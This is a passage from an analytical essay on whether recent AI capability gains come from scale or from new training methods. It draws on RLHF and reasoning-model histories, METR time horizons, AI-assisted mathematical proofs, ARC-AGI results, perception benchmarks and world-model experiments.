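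Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small because of how companies probably measure their progress. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and newer methods in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, the newer methods improved efficiency by a factor of about 3.3. Alternatively, the company can apply the 2026 methods to a run of the old size, 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that run, the gain is a factor of 2.5.

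The second figure is the right one if the stock of chips is fixed. Davidson guesses that companies use the first, which is too high, but not by much, because compute grew only threefold between the two models. The distortion is serious when a modern system is compared with one built before a thousandfold increase in compute. The transformer's growing lead over the LSTM doesn't affect a comparison with last year's methods, since both models are transformers.

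This weakens the case for applying the 88% to the present. The figure describes the field's progress since the LSTM, while a company that measures large gains over its own methods of a year ago has found something new in its algorithms or its data. With Davidson's numbers, however, the first calculation overstates progress by a third each year, an error that would compound to a factor of 13 over nine years.

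His argument also depends on a guess about what companies do internally. He has heard rumours of tenfold gains a year and assumes that they come from the first kind of calculation. A company that already runs such comparisons could check this without much difficulty by training a model with its newest methods at last year's scale and publishing the result. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies first among the figures they want released.

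## Case histories of how particular abilities were gained

Compute-equivalent gains cannot measure inventions that gave models a new ability, so the best evidence on these inventions is the history of each ability, including what researchers changed, whether they designed the change only for that purpose, and how much scale then added. Critics once said language models lacked the ability to follow instructions, reason in steps, work for hours on one task, and do original mathematics. Systems now do all four at least well enough to be useful.

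### Following instructions

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to continue text, so it tended to continue a request instead of fulfilling it. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI changed this with the help of about 40 contractors. First the contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts. Next the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict these rankings. For each pair of responses, training reduced the quantity

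−ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r₁ is the reward model's score for the response the contractor preferred and r₂ is its score for the other. If the preferred response scores one point higher, σ is 0.73, meaning the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person would prefer it. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. The team subtracted a penalty from the score when the language model drifted too far from its earlier behaviour, because it could otherwise have learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

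The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the team gave the largest model the same training, contractors preferred it to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had first seen a few examples of how to respond. The newly trained model made things up in 21% of its answers on tasks that required it to use only information in the prompt, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The two training stages for the largest model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the new training helped OpenAI's customers at the time more than a 100-fold increase in model size.

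The method was general, since researchers had first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, but the prompts and rankings were specific to this purpose. The model also generalized beyond this data. Over 96% of the training prompts were in English and few involved code, yet the model could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about a program.

This is strong evidence that an inexpensive change of method can matter more than a large increase in scale. But the contractors judged which answer was more helpful, and a small model can give more helpful answers than a large one without containing more knowledge. GPT-3 could already do many of the same tasks if the user worded the prompt carefully. The training made an existing ability reliable and easy to use, which is a smaller achievement than creating a new one.

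Scale mattered more when the instruction was hard to carry out. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could use written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. GPT-3 models with about 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters succeeded about 1% of the time, compared with 9% for the 6.7-billion model and 39% for the 175-billion model. Training the models to follow instructions, which had made a small model pleasant to use, made little difference on this task, with the largest scoring 36% and the two smallest under 3%.

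### Reasoning in steps

A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a model that has to answer immediately must fit the whole problem into that calculation. Writing down intermediate results lets it work in steps, using earlier results in later ones.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues at Google, showed that large models could solve more problems, without any change to their weights, when the prompt included a few worked examples with the reasoning written out. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 18% to 57%. Models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters gained little, because they wrote fluent steps that didn't follow from one another. The technique took little effort and worked on many kinds of problem, but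 a researcher who had tried it only on small models would have abandoned it.

Prompting could draw only on the habits of reasoning that a model had picked up from text. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. OpenAI disclosed little about how, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own version in a paper on its model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek's training on checkable answers resembled the kind that Khatri and colleagues later measured. An example shows how it can teach a habit of reasoning:

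1. The training software gives the model a problem with a known answer, such as how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5.
2. The model writes several attempts. They differ because it chooses each token partly at random. One attempt adds 33 multiples of 3 to 20 multiples of 5 and answers 53. Another notices that this counts 15, 30 and four other numbers twice, subtracts 6, and answers 47.
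3. A program checks only the final answers, and training makes every token of the successful attempt slightly more likely and every token of the failed one slightly less likely.
4. The software repeats this with many thousands of problems. Checking for double counting appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so the model does it more and more.

Crediting every step of a successful attempt is crude, because some steps may be useless or wrong and training reinforces those too. Over many problems, these errors tend to cancel out. Nobody has to write the reasoning for the model, and it can discover methods its trainers did not think of. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without any human demonstrations of reasoning at this stage. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%, and its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands,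 although nobody had told it to write more.

The same algorithm works on any task whose results a program can check. Transformer credits it with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but notes that most of a model's knowledge still comes from pretraining.

DeepSeek also applied similar reinforcement learning to a model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 47% on the same contest. When DeepSeek instead trained that model to imitate the reasoning of the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, it scored 72.6%. The smaller model was evidently capable of much better reasoning than reinforcement learning had produced in it. A large model was needed to discover that reasoning, at least with the amount of training DeepSeek tried.

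Reasoning models also upset forecasts. In June 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely predicted that the next generation of language models would disappoint. He withdrew the prediction half a year later in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, mainly because of these models. Within about a year, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 4.4% to about 72%. His forecast may have been reasonable for pretraining alone, since OpenAI's record of prediction error was nearly flat over much of this period. But he had not allowed for a new method that could get much better results from the same pretrained models.

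### Working for hours

The usual measure of how long AI systems can work is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which can be written as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × (log₂ H − log₂ t)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. H is the horizon. When t equals H, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%. A horizon of five hours therefore doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with five hours of work. If b were 0.6, that model would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about one hour. The horizon also measures the human's time, and the model may finish much sooner.

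METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of earlier models with a larger set of 228 tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added harder tasks with checkable answers for the newest models.

| Model | Released | Horizon | Margin of error |
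|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

By November 2026 the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, roughly half the seven months that METR had found for 2019 to 2025.

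The trend is more certain than the individual figures. METR's 2026 set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that uncertainty about human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. It remained untested whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the human times for those tasks too short and the growth look slower than it was.

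Equal multiples also do not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the rise from GPT-4 to the first reasoning models less impressive than it looks in the table, but does not affect the later growth from one hour to 27.

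The speed-up has several possible causes, and no public experiment separates them all. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is probably the most important. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of ability, all centred on programming and mathematics, where developers can apply such training most easily. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempted without external tools. Recent training had not focused on that setup. This is what one would expect if the training caused the speed-up, but there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

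Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent advance probably came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic verification, and from harnesses, the programs that organise an agent's work. When METR moved its tests to a different harness, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed from 56 to 57 minutes and that of o3 from 116 to 119. So the choice between two reasonable harnesses matters little. But both harnesses let the model run code and see the result, so the comparison does not show how a model would do without that.

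Long tasks also produce more text than a model can take in at once. Agent software deals with this by summarising earlier work or letting the model keep notes in files it can reread. Developers now train models to use these aids, so it is hard to say how much of the models' success on long tasks comes from the aids and how much from the training.

AI systems may have gained the ability to work for hours without a separate invention. Suppose a task is a chain of steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. A modest improvement in reliability, whether from a larger model, more training or learning to check work, can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long. Real tasks are less easily ruined because an agent can notice a mistake and fix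 it, which makes learning to check even more valuable.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's investigation of Anthropic looked at a broader index of ability, on which progress since October 2025 had been about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration. Compute growing at its usual rate could still have produced most of the underlying progress, with something else adding the extra speed. METR's main candidate for that extra speed is Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

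These figures come mainly from tasks that a program can score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that such tasks are less open-ended than ordinary work, rarely penalize mistakes, and involve no other agents. METR has since added tasks that require judgment, and the models did much worse on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

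### Research mathematics

Mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well because software can check an entire proof, not just a final number. The proof has to be written in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer verify that every step follows from the ones before. Developers can use the result to reward a model during training, or to discard failed attempts while it searches for a proof.

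In 2026 AI systems settled several of the best-known problems in mathematics. In September an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed at some points, as Scientific American reported. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts the number of primes below one trillion, about 37.6 billion, with an error of only 38,262. The proof limits how large such errors can become, no matter how far you count.

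Two more results followed in the first days of December. Anthropic published a five-page proof that settles the invariant subspace problem, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* in Matemáticas y sus fronteras. The problem is whether every well-behaved linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself, and an internal model found one that doesn't. OpenAI then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. Its internal model constructed four-dimensional spaces that can be deformed continuously, but not smoothly, into an ordinary sphere.

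The mathematical results of 2026 came mostly from general language models rather than systems built specially for mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialized systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, working on problems that people had first translated into formal language. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard with language models that read the problems in ordinary English. In July 2026, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, a general model, to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. OpenAI's chief scientist attributes the company's run of mathematical successes to a better pretrained model, which no one would build for mathematics alone.

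However, a model that seems general can have had a lot of specialised training. The K2 Team trained five versions of its model for different kinds of work, then merged them into what a user would see as one general system. Developers have favoured mathematics for reinforcement learning since o1. The 2026 models' mathematical ability may come from a broad improvement in reasoning, an enormous amount of practice on proofs, or both.

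Another explanation is the amount of computation spent on each problem. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), OpenAI's 10,000 agents together spent about a century of working time on Navier–Stokes, at a reported cost of millions of dollars. These figures do not show how many of the agents the proof needed.

A result from August came out of an attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude to try. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it did raise the share of these points known to satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. It worked in two sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming tool. All 650 or so ideas from the first session failed. In the second, Claude coordinated about 60 subordinate agents, wrote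 hundreds of small programs and downloaded 54 research papers. The two sessions produced about 31 million tokens. This looks like a wide search with a strong general model, in which most of the computation went into finding out what didn't work. According to Anthropic, two of its mathematicians then studied the result to see how it related to earlier work.

People's contribution is hardest to judge in the most famous case, the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. They started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers, so they needed a substitute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports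 that Alpöge found the substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) instead reports that Alpöge chose the general setting and Claude supplied the chain.

Both accounts draw on the same four-page note, but they differ on whether a human expert had the decisive idea and the model made it work, or the model had the idea after an expert pointed it in a promising direction. Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, quote Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts that Claude had worked out. A specialist who had thought about the problem since his student days took part throughout, so the proof does not clearly show what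 Claude can do alone.

Navier–Stokes raises a similar question. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a related problem using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI said it took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close to a solution. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI reached its answer by the route he and Alpöge were following, and OpenAI has denied wrongdoing. If OpenAI's agents started with a promising route, they had far less to search. The invariant subspace result is probably better evidence of independent discovery, because an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it afterwards.

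None of the four proofs was accompanied by a test that would separate the effect of method from that of scale, such as giving the same problem to a smaller model with the same training, or to the same model with a hundredth of the computation. The proofs do show that method and scale together can now solve problems well beyond those with known answers. In 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that training on checkable answers could achieve this. The proofs also surprised the models' developers. In August Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and three months later a different approach succeeded.

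### Few inventions and a biased sample

The four histories involve fewer inventions than abilities. Reinforcement learning from human preferences made models follow instructions, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers lies behind much of the progress in reasoning, long tasks and mathematics. These last three should therefore count as something closer to one success than three when judging whether new methods, or scale, can supply missing abilities. But because one method helped with several abilities, they also suggest that developers don't need a new invention for every ability that critics say is missing.

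In the two best-documented cases, human feedback and chain-of-thought prompting, the invention was also fairly simple and needed a large pretrained model to work well. Human feedback added under 2% to GPT-3's training compute, and chain-of-thought prompting added none. Both would have achieved much less with the networks of 2018. The middle reading predicts this pattern, in which research finds a way to use existing scale. The pattern is harder to reconcile with the strong reading, because a larger GPT-3 trained only to predict text would still have responded to many requests by writing more requests instead of answering them.

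But this list includes only abilities that systems gained. A list of abilities that critics named and developers failed to supply would include learning lastingly from experience. A fair history would follow every item on a list written in advance. Ouyang and colleagues wrote a short one in 2022, noting that their model hedged too much, struggled with several constraints at once, and accepted false premises, as when it offered several theories about why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Following up such lists would also show how many abilities improved gradually with scale, without any invention for a historian to record.

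The same bias affects the choice of mathematical problems. In October OpenAI published hundreds of solutions to open problems, but calculating a success rate also requires knowing how many problems its models tried. Companies have much more reason to announce proofs than to describe failures, although Anthropic's August work did report 650 discarded ideas.

Developers have also disclosed less as the results have become more important. In 2022 OpenAI published the number of prompts, the formulas and the compute for each training stage. DeepSeek published a good part of its recipe in 2025. The announcement of the Riemann proof did not name the version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. And when METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found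 most informative. Anthropic's reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of that information may concern the size of its training runs. But rivals can already buy chips, so Anthropic probably also has methods that it considers worth hiding.

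## Tests built to find what current systems lack

Because histories of successful inventions are a poor guide to what current systems lack, some researchers collect tasks that ordinary people find easy and leading models get wrong. They publish these tasks as a test and record how each new model does. They can sometimes trace an improvement in scores to more compute, a new kind of training, or better software around the model.

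### Novel puzzles

The best known of these tests is ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with red. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised solutions should help little. The puzzles assume only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. The non-profit ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and holds contests on them. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

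Scores on the first version hardly moved for years and then jumped. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Four years of progress, mostly in pretraining, had added 5 points, and reinforcement learning combined with long reasoning then added about 70. Giving o3 more compute added much less, about 5 points for each tenfold increase. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the format.

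When it launched its contest in 2024, ARC Prize called the belief that "scale is all you need" inaccurate. It introduced ARC-AGI-2 the next year with the words "Scale is not enough". The new puzzles kept the same format but were designed to resist brute-force search. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said his team had tested more than 400 people in San Diego, according to AI Engineer's account of his talk. People solved every puzzle in the set, but a human score of 100% on these tests doesn't mean that any one person solved them all, and a typical person would score lower.

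ARC Prize reported that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%, at 20 cents a puzzle. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), credits much of that year's progress to "refinement loops", in which a program proposes a solution and repeatedly revises it using feedback. Some competitive entries used networks with only 7 million parameters and no pretraining.

A year later, AI systems had nearly solved the puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% ARC Prize had set for its main award. Chen's system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Another entry, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

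These results are good evidence for research over size, since the contestants could not use the largest commercial models. But the open models they could use had also improved during the year, and any trained on the output of larger models had benefited from scaling done by others. The 76-million-parameter model is a clearer test of research without scaling, and it did far worse than the winners.

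### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced static puzzles with small turn-based games. Players are not told the rules or the goal. They have to press buttons to find out what they do, work out how to win, and apply what they learn to harder levels. At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported that people could solve every game and that frontier AI scored 0.26%. Chollet (2026) described the games as a test of exploration, goal-finding, modelling and planning without language or outside knowledge.

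GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1% that spring, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July GPT-5.6 reached 7.8%, a score that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for a model that could refute mathematical conjectures. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one version of the test and 99.9% on another.

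The two Astra scores come from the same model connected to the games by different software. Between requests, the standard software keeps only the notes the model chooses to write for itself. The alternative, called a provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. Faisal gives similar pairs of scores for two later results.

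| Model | Standard software | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score with the standard software, 81.2%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also lets us compare the effects of memory and extra reasoning. With the standard software, raising Astra's reasoning effort from "none" to "max" lifted its score from 35.2% to 62.7%. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even at "none", and higher settings added at most about 3 points. A run at maximum effort cost $17,332 with the adapter and $26,098 without it. Much of Astra's apparent failure to learn the games was therefore a failure to retain what it had already worked out, and changing the software fixed this when extra reasoning had not.

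New models raised scores on the standard software from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months, so memory doesn't explain all of the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research and large-scale work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which covers nearly every possible cause.

Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished it. Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that AI would eventually solve the games but would still need much more trial and error than people. The result is real evidence of sample efficiency, but only in a narrow sense, because it measures the experience Astra needed inside a game and leaves out its enormous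 amount of training beforehand. The human players also had a lifetime of experience, but much less than Astra had from training.

It is harder to establish whether Astra had practised on similar puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* had already warned that reasoning models' performance still depended on whether their training covered the relevant knowledge, which led to "new forms of benchmark contamination". A developer no longer needs leaked answers, because it can generate thousands of puzzles in the same style as the secret ones, without seeing them, and reward a model for solving them. Four leading companies reported ARC-AGI scores in their own documents in 2025, so they had a reason to do well, and ARC-AGI-3's public games were available for six months before Astra's result. Outsiders who don't know what Astra practised on cannot tell how much of its score reflects a general ability to explore.

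A system can also score high without a giant model. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. It had earlier won a mid-contest prize with a small open-source language model that, according to ARC Prize, treats each game as a programming problem and plays by writing and running Python. The contest and the commercial leaderboard use different conditions, so Tufa's score isn't directly comparable with Astra's, but it still shows that better methods could close much of the gap.

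ARC Prize designs each version of its test around what current models cannot yet do, so a very low first score is close to guaranteed and doesn't predict how the next models will perform. The 0.26% in March was therefore not a sign that language models would never explore well. ARC Prize calls Astra's high score a major milestone but doesn't regard it as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world.

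### Easy questions

Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) based *Humanity's First Exam* on elementary AI errors that people had shared on social media, writing new questions to test for the same kinds of error. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if reviewers thought the failure absurd for a model that could do so much else. The exam has 544 questions, in groups of four close variants.

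The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given several tries, they could solve all the families of questions. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to answer every variant correctly on every try, the five averaged 85.8%, and one of the weaker models scored 18.6%.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes fall at random, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. But the exam also separates missing abilities, where a model never solves a question, from unreliable ones, where it solves the question on, say, three tries out of four. An ordinary score combines the two. Nearly all of the best models' errors came from unreliability. That can matter just as much to someone who wants to hand over a job, because a clerk who misreads one invoice in thirty needs a supervisor.

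The deficit is shrinking. In May or June, at least one leading model got each question wrong, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports "significant progress" over the six months before the launch. Neither document gives a cause for this, such as larger models or better training. The failure rate also doesn't measure how often a model will get ordinary easy questions wrong, because the researchers had removed the easy questions that every model on their panel got right.

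Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning, one kind of scaling, helps unevenly. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved performance there much less than on questions about text and symbols. A likely reason is that the model reasons from whatever it took from the picture, so if it has seen a yellow letter as white, it can still be wrong however long it reasons.

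*TuringSpace* (2026) found a similar weakness when models had to act on what they saw. In the test, models click and drag to try to solve visual puzzles like those websites use to keep out bots. Misperception caused 57.1% of failures, most often because the model misjudged depth in a flat image of a three-dimensional scene. Models also misread the results of their own actions, so seeing those results often failed to correct their mistakes.

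GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of its 375 attempts, while the weaker Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Of the 56 additional failures, 39 were errors of perception, but all three models tested had about equal difficulty predicting how objects would move. A stronger model isn't necessarily a larger one, though, and *TuringSpace* can't show which difference between the two companies' models led to fewer perception errors.

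People make mistakes of this sort too. *FlowBench* (2026) asked people and models where objects in a picture would be relative to each other after a movement. On questions such as which object was closer, people were right 87.2% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94.2%. On whether something lay within a given distance, people fell to 71.3% and Astra to 85.6%. People erred mainly because they failed to update their mental picture of the scene after the movement. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. The models reached these scores without any special component for three-dimensional space, which researchers have often thought necessary, but *FlowBench* could not determine whether scale or data had made up for the lack of one.

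Progress in perception is also uneven. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), the first eight models tested all failed the same 461 of 2,876 questions in each of three runs. GPT-6 Astra, added later, ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested but did worse than Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour. The specific training each company chose probably matters a good deal, since one would expect the best model to lead in nearly every ability if perception simply followed general strength.

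### Does the model have a map?

The failure to predict motion raises an older suspicion that language models learn which words or moves tend to follow one another without learning how the underlying situation works. A system with a world model, an internal representation of the situation, could predict what its actions would cause. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, is building an alternative design around this ability. Two experiments on small transformers give opposite impressions of whether training a model only to predict what comes next can give it a world model.

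Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. After training on about 20 million randomly generated games, roughly one in 10,000 of its predicted moves was illegal. The researchers then trained a second, small network, called a probe, to predict from the transformer's internal numbers whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. The probe was wrong less than 2% of the time.

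The numbers could have correlated with the board without affecting the choice of move, so the researchers altered them until the probe read a board with one disc flipped. The transformer then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board, so it was evidently using these numbers to choose moves.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models proposed legal turns almost every time, as they would if they had learned the street map. The researchers then checked whether the models treated routes that led to the same junction, with the same destination, as equivalent. The same continuations should be possible from there however the car arrived, but the model trained on shortest routes often treated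 such cases as different. When the researchers drew the map implied by its directions, it included streets that do not exist, some of them running over the top of others.

The flaw also made the model worse at handling detours than a driver with a map would be. When the researchers forced a detour at just 1% of turns, the share of journeys the model completed correctly fell from nearly all to about two-thirds.

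The difference between the two results lies largely in the data. The New York model trained on random routes through the city recovered a much more coherent map than the one trained on efficient routes. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a model trained on random games did better than one trained on championship games. Random games include strange positions that experts avoid, so a model has to learn the rules rather than rely on the habits of expert play. This supports Amodei's emphasis on broad data, and it is a reason not to judge a model by whether its answers are usually right. Neither experiment shows whether a large modern model has coherent maps of more complicated things, such as a company or a court case.

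Astra's behaviour on ARC-AGI-3 suggests a way around the problem. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as short logical rules, in a shorthand it made up. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", recorded a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. When the researchers let it run code, it built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. A system can inspect a written model and correct it when a prediction fails, which the New York transformer could not do with the map in its weights. However, the rules of a small, predictable game are much easier to write down than those of a negotiation.

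### Learning on the job

Tests of memory show a gap that has lasted longer. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), scores each of ten abilities out of 10.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
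| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Over the two years between these models, most scores rose, some dramatically. The score for storing new long-term memories stayed at zero, even though the companies used more compute and new methods. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that very long inputs can hide this gap, since a model that rereads everything each time may look as if it remembers. The equal weights are a judgement, however, and different weights would change the totals. Hearing matters little for mathematics, for example, and the 2026 proofs came from systems that learn nothing lasting from the work.

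Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview with Amodei included a long exchange about how much the gap matters. Patel gave the example of his video editors, who over several months learn what he and his audience like and become far more useful than they were in their first week. He had spent years trying to build tools from language models for simple work with text, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He still hired people because the models did "a seven-out-of-ten job" and he couldn't coach them towards a nine.

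He also saw a sign of weakness in the companies' spending on practice environments that teach models to use particular programs, such as the messaging service Slack. He asked why anybody would bother with these if models were about to learn new software by trying it, as a person does.

Amodei replied that the environments serve the same purpose as GPT-2's web pages. Developers want enough variety for the skill to generalise, and no single program matters. He placed model training somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because a newborn's brain already has a good deal of structure while a new network starts with random weights. On this view, what a model learns from its input while working is a weaker and shorter version of learning on the job. A person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. He thought broad training and long inputs together might be enough for his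 "country of geniuses", and would at least cover a large part of it.

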